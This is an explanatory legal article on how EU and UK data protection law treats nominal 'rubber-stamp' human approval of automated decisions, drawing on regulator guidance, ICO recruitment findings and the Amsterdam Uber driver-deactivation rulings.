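# Rubber-stamp human approval and the rules on solely automated decisions

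## What Article 22 restricts and why a human signature matters

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) restricts fully automated decisions that have serious consequences for people, such as refusing credit or rejecting a job application. If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the organisation has fewer obligations to whoever the decision is about. This gives organisations an incentive to have an employee approve what their software has already decided.

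Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate from an applicant's data how likely she is to repay a loan. The estimate falls below the bank's cut-off, so the software drafts a refusal. An employee signs the letter and moves on to the next one. Is this a human decision or an automated one?

Whether Article 22 covers a signed loan refusal depends on what the employee did before signing. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the group of regulators that then advised on EU data protection law, compare two online loan applications. In the first, a person decides whether to lend with the help of a machine-produced profile. In the second, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result without "any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Article 22 covers only the second. A signed refusal looks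 like the first from outside, but if the employee merely passed on the model's result, the approval is a rubber stamp and the regulators still count the decision as solely automated.

### The three conditions

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union listed three conditions that must all hold before Article 22(1) applies. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, a passage of the GDPR's preamble that explains the article, gives examples.

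The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, partly because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The recital's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The recital gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of decisions produced by automated processing alone. Software that rejects applicants before anyone at the company has looked at them would meet this condition. Such processing often includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their performance at work or their finances. But a decision can be automated without profiling. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on evidence from a camera.

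The credit refusal also meets the condition about effects, because the Working Party lists eligibility for credit among the "similarly significant" effects, alongside access to health services, jobs and university places. Its examples of legal effects are a cancelled contract, a denied housing benefit and a refusal of entry to a country. Most targeted advertising has neither kind of effect. For example, an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop aimed at women in Brussels between 25 and 35 would not normally count.

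A bank can do little about two of these conditions. A refusal is a decision however the bank words it, and losing a loan matters to the applicant whoever made the decision. The bank has more control over whether the decision is "solely" automated, because it can always put an employee into the process.

### What the rule requires when it applies

Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and the applicant is the data subject. When all three conditions hold, the controller may not take the decision unless an exception in Article 22(2) covers it. Regulators and the Court read the article as a prohibition, so the applicant does not have to object first.

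One exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Working Party reads "necessary" narrowly, so the exception does not apply if the controller could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. As an example of necessity, it describes an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without first using software to sift them. A lender with a few dozen applications a week would find it harder to argue that automation is necessary.

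EU or national law can also authorise solely automated decisions, such as those used to monitor fraud and tax evasion (Recital 71), if that law sets out safeguards. The remaining exception is the person's explicit consent. Under Recital 71, solely automated decisions should not concern children, though the Working Party does not treat this as an absolute ban.

Decisions made under an exception still require safeguards. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human at the controller look at the case ("human intervention"), to give their point of view, and to challenge the outcome. Where the controller relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that these must include the same three rights, as well as sound statistical methods and measures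 against errors and discrimination.

Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories, including data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use this data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. This limit can apply even if the controller never asked for such data. The Working Party notes that a record of someone's food shopping, combined with data on the food's quality and energy content, may reveal information about their health.

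Controllers must also inform people about decisions under Article 22. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require the controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

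The Court of Justice of the European Union first made clear how much explanation this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as too poor a risk. The Vienna court that handled her case saw clear signs that the assessment firm had then misinformed her: the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked her as unable to pay the €10. The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a person in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied, because without it she could not make real use of her right to contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since an ordinary reader could not follow either. One workable method is to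 tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, according to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### The same refusal inside and outside the rule

The table sets out what the bank owes the loan applicant in each case. The data, the model and the refusal are the same, and the cases differ only in whether an employee really considered her application before the bank refused it.

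| | Inside Article 22: nobody really considered it | Outside Article 22: an employee really considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to decide this way | Contract necessity, an authorising law or explicit consent | Any of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases, including the bank's legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving substantial public interest | Any of the GDPR's general conditions for such data |
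| Information in advance | Use of automated decision-making, its logic and its consequences | Use of profiling and of a decision based on it |
| Information on request | Her data and profile, and an explanation of how the system reached the result | Her data and profile |
| After the refusal | A right to human intervention, to comment and to contest | No such right under Article 22 |

The difference in information is slightly less clear-cut than the table suggests. Articles 13 to 15 require an account of the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so one could argue that the duty sometimes covers other decisions too. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party considers such an account good practice outside Article 22, but insists only that the person receive enough information to make the processing fair.

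The bank faces fewer requirements in the right-hand column. It does not need staff to hear challenges from the people it turns down, and it can rely on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires it to weigh those interests against the applicant's but does not require her agreement. That basis is not enough within Article 22. If none of the exceptions applies, the bank cannot use the left-hand column, and the Working Party advises a controller in that position not to proceed.

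The same guidelines describe a lawful way to avoid the restriction, which is to increase human involvement until the decision is no longer fully automated. That takes staff time on every file, but a signature takes only a few seconds. If nobody checks whether a real review took place, the bank gets the lighter duties with almost no extra work. This gives banks an incentive to rubber-stamp decisions, and the incentive is strongest when there are many applications and each is worth little.

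The rest of the GDPR still applies when a decision falls outside Article 22. The bank needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must follow the principles in Article 5. It has to process data fairly and openly, collect them for a stated purpose, keep them accurate and secure, hold only what it needs for only as long as it needs, and be able to demonstrate all this. The applicant can still see her data and have mistakes corrected, both in the score and in the data behind it. In some circumstances she can have data erased. If the bank relies on its legitimate interests, she can also object to the processing, and the bank must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue.

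The duty to carry out an impact assessment, a written study of the risks that a system poses to people, also applies when a person signs off on the decision. Article 35 requires one where a controller evaluates people systematically and extensively and bases significant decisions on the results. Because the article's wording is "based" on automated processing, without "solely", the Working Party concludes that it also covers decisions in which people take part. The Working Party wants the controller to record in the assessment how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage. A bank that relies on its employees' signatures should therefore already have a document describing what those employees do.

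These remaining rights are of limited use to someone who thinks the refusal was wrong. The Working Party discusses a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never falls ill, because it only gave a probability. A low credit score is hard to challenge for the same reason. The applicant may correct a wrong address or an old debt and add a statement to her file, but if the data are right, she has no general right under the GDPR to have anyone at the bank reconsider the refusal.

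### Involvement before the decision, intervention after it

Recital 71 of the GDPR uses the phrase "human intervention" both for the person who is missing from automated recruitment and for the person whom a rejected applicant may ask to look at the decision later. These roles are easy to confuse, so it helps to use separate terms for them.

Meaningful human involvement before a decision takes effect means that the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. Human intervention is a safeguard that the controller owes when Article 22 does apply, and it comes after the decision, at the request of the person concerned. A bank with an excellent appeals team has met part of its duty under Article 22(3), but Article 22 still covers its refusals because the model alone made each initial decision, including those about the many people who never appeal.

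Intervening after a decision also involves different work from considering a file beforehand. Whoever intervenes must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and the Working Party expects them to thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant supplies. An employee who considers a file before the decision may never hear from the applicant.

Article 22 lets an applicant ask for a person to review a refusal only if a machine made the decision. That makes sense if a person has already considered the case. But if a bank employee only signed the refusal and the bank treats it as a human decision, the applicant gets no human consideration either before or after the refusal.

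### Where "solely" came from

The restriction predates the GDPR by four decades. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces it to the French data protection act of January 1978. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two rules for decisions that involve judging someone's behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person's character at all. An administrative body or a private company could, so long as the profile was not the "seul fondement", or sole basis. The word "sole" therefore began in the looser rule. The act also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

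Few countries copied the French rule before the European Commission took it up in its proposals for a data protection directive. In 1990 the Commission argued that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and that institutions should not judge them on their "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it also worried that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and give up their own responsibility. This second worry concerns people who do take part in decisions, such as the bank employee with the pile of letters. Yet the draft covered only decisions based "solely" on automatic processing. The Commission explained that data processing could aid a decision but that human judgement had to have its place. Its example of a decision without that judgement was an employer rejecting a job-seeker purely on the result of a computerised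 psychological test.

Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive (European Union, 1995) required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to such decisions. It kept the word "solely" and limited the right to processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Its example of a safeguard was an arrangement that let the person put their point of view, and it did not mention a human reviewer.

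Bygrave recognized early that the article's reach depends on how "solely" is read. A very strict reading would leave the article with no practical effect, because people write the programs and so no decision is wholly automatic. He proposed a relative reading, under which the article should cover any case where no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome. This would include a decision that formally bears someone's name if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final. He still thought the article weak and compared it to a house of cards, because the whole right collapses if a single condition fails.

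The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects, and mentions profiling only as one kind of processing it covers. It added explicit consent to the exceptions, human intervention to the safeguards, and a separate limit on sensitive data. It kept the word "solely" without defining it. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the Commission has since tried to change the interpretation of the article as a prohibition.

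## How regulators tell a real review from a nominal one

The GDPR does not define "solely", so data protection authorities have had to work out how much a reviewer must do before a decision counts as human. The Spanish and Dutch authorities both start from a passage in the guidelines of the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party. Under that passage, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies machine-made profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

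For the bank employee with the pile of refusals, authority means the bank lets her grant a loan the model would refuse. Competence means she can tell when the model has probably gone wrong. To consider the relevant data, she has to open the file, because only checking that the score is below the cut-off repeats the software's work. In the Working Party's example of a real review, which goes slightly further, the software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and "takes account of other factors" before deciding.

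"Actual influence" is hard to judge when a reviewer always agrees with the model. An employee who reads every file carefully and agrees each time has an override rate of zero, and so does a colleague who signs without reading, because neither changes any of the system's outputs. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) addressed this problem in guidance that the legal blog Data Protection Report summarised in *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO wanted firms' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may count as solely automated. A low override rate is therefore a reason to ask for evidence, and the careful employee's work helps the bank only if the bank can show that she did it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026),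 a chapter of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), also tells organisations to record how a person took part.

The Working Party last revised its guidelines on 6 February 2018. Rijo notes that its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them on 25 May 2018. The Board does not appear to have revised them since. Its page of guidance on the subject, *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking*, lists no replacement, and Rijo still took the test from the 2018 text in October 2026.

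In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, conceded that nobody had yet fully defined what makes a review meaningful. The draft's most useful addition is that reviewers should be able to judge whether the algorithm's data are enough or whether something else matters too. If they have no room for that judgement, the decision may still count as solely automated. An algorithm may treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A reviewer could catch either mistake if she is allowed to look beyond the form and, if necessary, contact the person.

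The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its final guidance in July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect a decision's outcome. The authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about profiling, and Uber has appealed (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

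### The Spanish criteria

In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) breaks the Working Party's test into qualities that an organisation can check separately: the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

Authority means that the organisation has given the reviewer the power to change the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who lacks it. When an inmate applies for parole, a judge makes the decision, and the report on the inmate includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending. The officer cannot change the prediction or the decision, and only ensures that the decision is enforced. That work does not count as human involvement in the decision, even if it includes signing forms. Whether the judge's work counts depends on what the judge does with the prediction.

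A competent reviewer can evaluate the decision and the system behind it, including the system's limits. If software produces a medical diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional from the relevant specialty to be involved, because only such a person could make an informed challenge to the diagnosis. A signature from an administrator, or from a doctor in an unrelated field, would not meet this standard even if the hospital's rules allowed that person to reject the diagnosis. General training may also be insufficient when a decision has peculiarities that the reviewer must learn.

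Capacity covers the practical means to use this authority and competence. The AEPD describes a reviewer who is qualified and well equipped but must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, with no time left for other duties. Reviewers may also lack time because a decision takes effect before anyone could step in. For example, if a system turns a traveller away from a flight, the traveller has missed it by the time a reviewer opens the case. Reviewers also need software that lets them intervene, and information about the system as well as the person, such as how the organisation collected the input data and what context the system left out.

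Reviewers are not independent if they are under pressure not to disagree with the system. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage employees from questioning it by limiting how many results they can dispute or penalising them for doing so. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an example from insurance, where paying fewer claims is in the insurer's financial interest. An intermediary that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers and the people who design its algorithm that decisions should not favour policyholders too often, so the reviewers are under pressure to limit approvals even though they have the formal power to approve any claim.

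A reviewer can have all of this and still defer to the machine, which is a failure of diligence. The AEPD attributes this to a bias towards authority, in which people rarely or never question an automated result. Automation bias is closely related and means following a system's output when other information should lead a person to depart from it. As a remedy, the AEPD proposes reviewing the decision process continuously, sometimes with more than one supervisor.

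Diligence is also the hardest quality to document in advance. A bank can prove an employee's authority with a job description, her competence with training records and her capacity with staffing figures, but none of these shows whether she read a particular application.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's 2026 report *Recruitment rewired* looks at how employers carry out such reviews. It is based on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, not on an audit or investigation.

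Many of the tools give candidates a suitability or "fit" score. An algorithm analyses each candidate's written application or skills test, then scores the candidate using weights that the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability or resourcefulness. Employers generally told the ICO that they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select the candidates who would go on to the next stage. Most therefore thought that people made the decisions and the tools only supported them.

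In the chapter on reviewers in *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO found that employers were in practice using tools that score job candidates to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. For those candidates, managers were either rubber-stamping the score or, in some cases, doing nothing.

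This evidence shows that the practice exists among employers who believed they were complying, but not how common it is. The ICO does not say how many of the employers had the problem, and companies that agree to talk to a regulator may not be typical. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

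The finding also casts doubt on what organisations report about their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its new guidance's likely effects, cites government surveys. In one, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, but 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. In another, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. But the employers in the recruitment study also saw their tools as decision support, and the ICO found that the human involvement there was often nominal. Surveys that ask companies whether a person checks the output will therefore miss many solely automated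 decisions.

### One manager, three colours

In an ICO case study, an employer's tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can see both the rating and the candidate's answers. The employer has trained the manager to review all the scores, but the manager looks at the green candidates first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Some amber candidates may get a review.

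The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so those decisions are solely automated. For candidates who get through, a manager has weighed up the score, the profile and the answers. The ICO does not classify the amber group as a whole. By its reasoning, whether an amber decision is solely automated must depend on whether the manager considered that candidate's answers, even though the tool, the manager and the click are the same in every case.

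The employer's training does not change this, because the ICO looked at what the manager actually did with each application. The training had told the manager to review applications properly, and the manager had access to the information needed to do so.

For a rejected candidate, the decision that matters is her own rejection. An employer might reply that the process has a single decision, the choice of a shortlist, and that a person plainly made it. But *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's draft guidance, warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily be wrong about whether a person took part at the right point. The manager's careful reading of other candidates' answers had no bearing on whether the rejected candidate's score was right.

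It was fine for the manager to start with the green candidates, since someone has to be read first. In a contrasting ICO example, an AI tool analyses interview answers and ranks the candidates. The recruiter goes through all of the scores, profiles and answers, and has other material such as CVs to draw on, before progressing or rejecting each person. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement, even though software ranked the candidates first.

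### Forms of nominal approval

A reviewer's approval can be nominal for several reasons, which need different remedies. More reading time, for example, won't help a reviewer who has no power to change the result.

The ICO's draft guidance says that, for every decision about a person, a reviewer should assess the decision at a point where the review can affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion to alter it, understand the system, and take account of the relevant data. A manager who confirms two hundred rejections with one click, without considering the individual cases, does not meet these criteria. Spot checks fail for the same reason. If a bank examines one refusal in twenty, the decisions about the other nineteen applicants have had no human involvement. Confirming decisions together does not necessarily fail, because a manager who has read twenty files before approving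 them with one click has still considered each case.

The manager in the ICO's case study reviews only favourable results. Employers have a reason to work this way, since they will have to interview and pay the people they select. A bank has a similar reason to look harder at the loans it is about to grant, because a bad loan loses it money, while a wrongly refused customer usually goes elsewhere. But refused applicants need the protection most, and for them the machine's result is final. The ICO therefore wants employers who rely on human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage.

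A reviewer who sees only a score cannot tell whether it is wrong. The Working Party requires reviewers to consider all the relevant data, which rules out relying on the score alone. The ICO says employers whose managers rely only on fit scores must either change the process or apply the safeguards for automated decisions. Access to more data helps only if the reviewer uses it.

Lateness at work is a good test case for how much a reviewer needs to see beyond the data the system used. The ICO describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful human involvement. It does not specify whether the manager looked at anything except the attendance record. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives a similar example in which an algorithm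 flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist appointment that day. If the manager in the ICO's example could not have taken such an appointment into account, the warning might count as solely automated under the Dutch authority's approach. The manager's involvement is probably meaningful only if the manager was free to ask why the employee was late.

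Even a reviewer with the full file may defer to an algorithm's score. The Dutch authority imagines an algorithm that rates a candidate 9 based on a cover letter, and an interviewer who then thinks the candidate lacks leadership qualities. The interviewer may start to doubt that impression because it is harder to explain than a score.

One sign of a nominal review is that the reviewer cannot change the result. The AEPD's prison officer has no power to do so. Other reviewers have the power on paper but cannot use it, because the software has no option to change the result or because their employer punishes disagreement. The ICO's 2019 guidance, as relayed by Data Protection Report, requires that reviewers be confident they will not suffer for overriding the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations ask how a reviewer can go against the algorithm, and whether she can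 disregard, complement or correct its data. A bank would do badly on both points if it let an employee refer a doubtful refusal to her supervisor but counted each referral against her.

Managers and psychologists often help to configure the models that produce fit scores, and an employer may argue that every result therefore reflects their judgement. The ICO rejects this argument because design takes place long before the tool processes any real candidate, so it cannot alter a specific outcome. Bygrave noted that if design counted as human involvement, no decision would ever be solely automated. The ICO also doesn't count people who only enter the data, because the system still makes the decision.

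The line can be hard to draw because people sometimes do decide a case in advance. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO regards that as a person's decision, which the software merely applies. A lettings platform is different if its system analyses someone's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent an expensive property, because the system is evaluating the person. A recruiter who rejects everyone without a required licence is closer to the shop. The bank in the earlier example is closer to the lettings platform. A person chose the cut-off, but the model estimated how likely the applicant was to repay, so the refusal was not a human decision.

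### Real review or open automation

The ICO lets employers whose managers rubber-stamp scores choose between two remedies. They can change their processes so that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, which takes those decisions outside the rules on automated decisions. Or they can accept that the decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards in UK law, which are telling people about the decision, letting them make representations, giving them human intervention and letting them contest the result.

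The ICO asks for consistency within each stage of hiring, so an employer with several stages could apparently let software make the first cut openly, with safeguards, and have people consider everyone who remains.

Candidates might sometimes be better off with an openly automated rejection that they can challenge than with a rejection from a tired manager who only glanced at their application. The Dutch authority points out that human reviewers have their own biases, and that reducing these can be a reason to use an algorithm. In the ICO's research on public attitudes, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs, but warier of tools that rely more on profiling, such as online behavioural assessments.

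Employers can drop a nominal review more easily in the UK than in the EU. Since February 2026, the UK's new Articles 22A to 22D have generally allowed solely automated decisions with safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data. Under the EU's Article 22, an employer that drops the nominal review still needs one of the exceptions. If none applies, it must carry out a real review.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The regulator published it for consultation on 31 March 2026, and the introduction to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) said that the regulator would withdraw the previous version only once it had finalised the new one. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final text later in the year, but on 13 November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance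 on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. By then a new body, the Information Commission, had replaced the ICO and taken over its functions on 30 September, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

Most changes in the draft follow from the new UK legislation. The ICO added material on which decisions fall within the rules, set out the remaining restrictions, and wrote a new section on safeguards and people's rights. The idea of a real review changed much less. Parliament put the words "meaningful human involvement" into the law, but the ICO regards this as clarifying its existing position that involvement must be active and not a rubber stamp. An employer therefore gains little by waiting for the final version before checking how its managers treat low-scoring candidates.

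The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator must take into account when it enforces the law. Regulations requiring the regulator to prepare the code came into force on 12 May 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn, asking companies how they apply data protection law to AI agents, including the rules on automated decisions.

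## How the Uber and Ola cases tested claims of human review

Amsterdam courts applied the test for rubber-stamping to Uber, a ride-hailing company that had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud. Uber maintained that people in a specialist team, not its software, had made those decisions. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021. Two years later, the Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers because Uber had described a review process but had shown very little of what its reviewers did.

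The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, began the challenge in October 2020. Three of the drivers came from the UK and the fourth from Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). They went to court in Amsterdam because Uber controls its drivers' data from the Netherlands. An Uber spokesperson quoted in HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms* said the company had deactivated the drivers "only [...] after manual reviews by our specialist team".

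The drivers wanted Uber to explain how it had reached its decisions. The Amsterdam courts read Article 15 of the GDPR as giving them no right to an explanation if Uber's employees had really made those decisions. So by arguing that its reviewers had made them, Uber was also defending its refusal to reveal how its fraud detection worked.

### How Uber described its fraud checks

*Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (Zwenne, 2023), a set of lecture slides for lawyers, quotes Uber's account to the District Court. Uber said that software first looks for signs of possible fraud. Uber then either warns the driver or has a member of its "Risk team" investigate, depending on how serious the activity is or how long it has gone on.

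The investigator follows internal protocols, which list indicators of different kinds of fraud. She has to analyse the software's signals together with the facts and circumstances, and then confirm fraud or rule it out. She can also use other facts she considers relevant from her own knowledge and experience. If she finds a consistent pattern of fraud, the team can close the account, but only if two members agree. If they disagree, a third member investigates.

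*Uber judgment*, a note on the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the software was called ERAF and applied dozens of rules. The team worked in Krakow.

After a fraud signal, Uber's system first blocked the driver's access to the app until the driver contacted an Uber employee. The District Court concluded that no person took part in imposing this temporary block.

If Uber's investigators worked as the company described, their permanent account closures would be hard to call rubber-stamp approvals. They could disagree with the software by ruling out fraud, and they were supposed to look beyond its output, as in the Working Party's example of a real review. Uber also required a second person to agree, which many employers and banks would not do.

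Some of Uber's other statements fit this account less well. BDK Advokati notes that Uber told users in its privacy notice at the time that it used automated decision-making, for example to deactivate users found to have committed fraud. Uber's messages to three of the four drivers did not specify what they had done wrong. Uber told all four that the decision was final and that it could not reactivate their accounts.

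### Two rulings in early 2021

Within about two weeks, the District Court issued two judgments on Uber's deactivations, with opposite results. The cases were separate, and the court did not closely examine what Uber's reviewers did in either one.

The earlier ruling is a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not appear. Zwenneblog (2022) dates it to 24 February 2021, although it became widely known only in April. The court declared that Uber had based the decisions in that case solely on automated processing, and ordered it to reinstate six drivers. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* quotes Uber's complaint that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". Uber said it had only just learned of the case. Because nobody had presented Uber's side to the court, the judgment is poor evidence of how Uber made its decisions,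 and it gives no guidance on how much human review is enough.

The ruling of 11 March 2021 concerned the four drivers who wanted an explanation. This time Uber appeared and described the Risk team. The court found that two employees made the final decision and that this was meaningful human involvement. It therefore refused the drivers' request for information about the algorithm.

EU Law Analysis (2021) attributes the March ruling to a rule of Dutch civil procedure rather than to a considered approval of Uber's process. Under that rule, a court treats one party's statement as proven if the other party does not contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team, so the court accepted it.

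A driver who receives a short message about fraud cannot tell whether two people in Krakow discussed the case or whether anyone opened the file. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported a similar objection from the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers get their data. They said the 2021 rulings required drivers to prove that they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency, even though they needed transparency to prove it.

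### What the Court of Appeal found missing

The Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. Uber again relied on its Risk team, saying that at least one member had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court was not persuaded this work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The barristers' chambers Fountain Court also reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop" and overturned the earlier finding.

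Both courts started from the Working Party's idea that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. They seem to have differed mainly about evidence. The District Court relied on a description of how the team was supposed to work, whereas the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the team had done, in these drivers' cases and more generally.

Uber did not explain how its employees influenced the decisions about the three drivers. It told the court that it had protocols and required two people to agree, but under such a rule both people could still accept the software's signal without further thought. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the drivers or given them a chance to respond before it closed their accounts.

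According to WageIndicator, Uber also gave the court no examples or figures from other cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then kept the account open or closed it based on that conversation. A company that investigates every suspected fraud by hand should be able to find such examples. Even a few anonymised files in which an investigator had cleared a driver would have shown that the team's work could change the result.

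Override rates can therefore also support an organisation's claim that its review is real. A low rate is a reason to ask for evidence, while cases where reviewers disagreed with the system already provide some. Such cases do not prove that the reviewers looked properly at the complainant's case, but they make it more plausible. For the bank employee with her pile of refusals, useful records would include the loans she granted against the model's result, her notes on what she weighed, and any questions she put to applicants.

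The judgment's identifier is ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, but WageIndicator files it under 796, the number of a separate Uber case decided the same day. After describing the court's criticism of the Krakow team, WageIndicator's summary also ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. The District Court had reached that conclusion, but the Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the drivers.

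### Who had to supply the evidence

According to the Court of Appeal's reasoning, quoted by Zwenne, the drivers had to state, and if necessary prove, that Uber had based the decisions solely on automated processing. Uber therefore did not have to prove from the outset that its reviews were real. But because Uber held most of the information about any human role, it had a heightened duty to give reasons when it denied the drivers' claim.

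The drivers claimed that no person had taken a real part in the decisions. Uber denied this, and the court asked whether the denial was specific enough, given what Uber alone could know. In 2023 it found that for three of the drivers the denial was not specific enough. It could therefore treat their claim as established, although they had never seen how Uber's Risk team worked. Dutch procedure allows a court to accept a claim that the other side has not properly contested. The same rule had helped Uber in 2021, when the drivers failed to contest its account.

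Zwenneblog (2023) discusses whether this partially reverses the burden of proof. Formally it does not, because the drivers would still have had to prove their case if Uber had given a detailed answer. But the practical effect is similar when the company answers only in general terms.

The Court of Appeal could have gone further in the Uber case. Three weeks earlier, in a collective action against Facebook, the Amsterdam District Court had decided that data protection law departs from the ordinary Dutch rule on proof. It required Facebook Ireland to prove that it had properly informed its users, partly because the company held most of the relevant facts. The Court of Appeal relied on much the same consideration, but only to demand a fuller answer from Uber. The two disputes were about different duties, so the judgments do not necessarily conflict.

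The lesson for an organisation that relies on human review is to keep evidence about individual cases from the beginning, because what a reviewer considered may be impossible to reconstruct years later. The approach depends on Dutch civil procedure, and courts elsewhere may divide the work between the parties differently. A regulator, by contrast, can investigate a company itself and does not have to depend on what a driver manages to contest.

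### The driver who had an interview

The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute this. The Court of Appeal thought the interview made it plausible enough that a person had really been involved. Uber's message to this driver had also described the behaviour that led to the deactivation, unlike its messages to the other three.

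| | Three successful drivers | Interviewed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message | No specific details of the breach | Described the behaviour |
| Contact before deactivation | No evidence of any | A personal interview, which nobody disputed |
| Court's view of the decision | Solely automated | Actual human involvement plausible |
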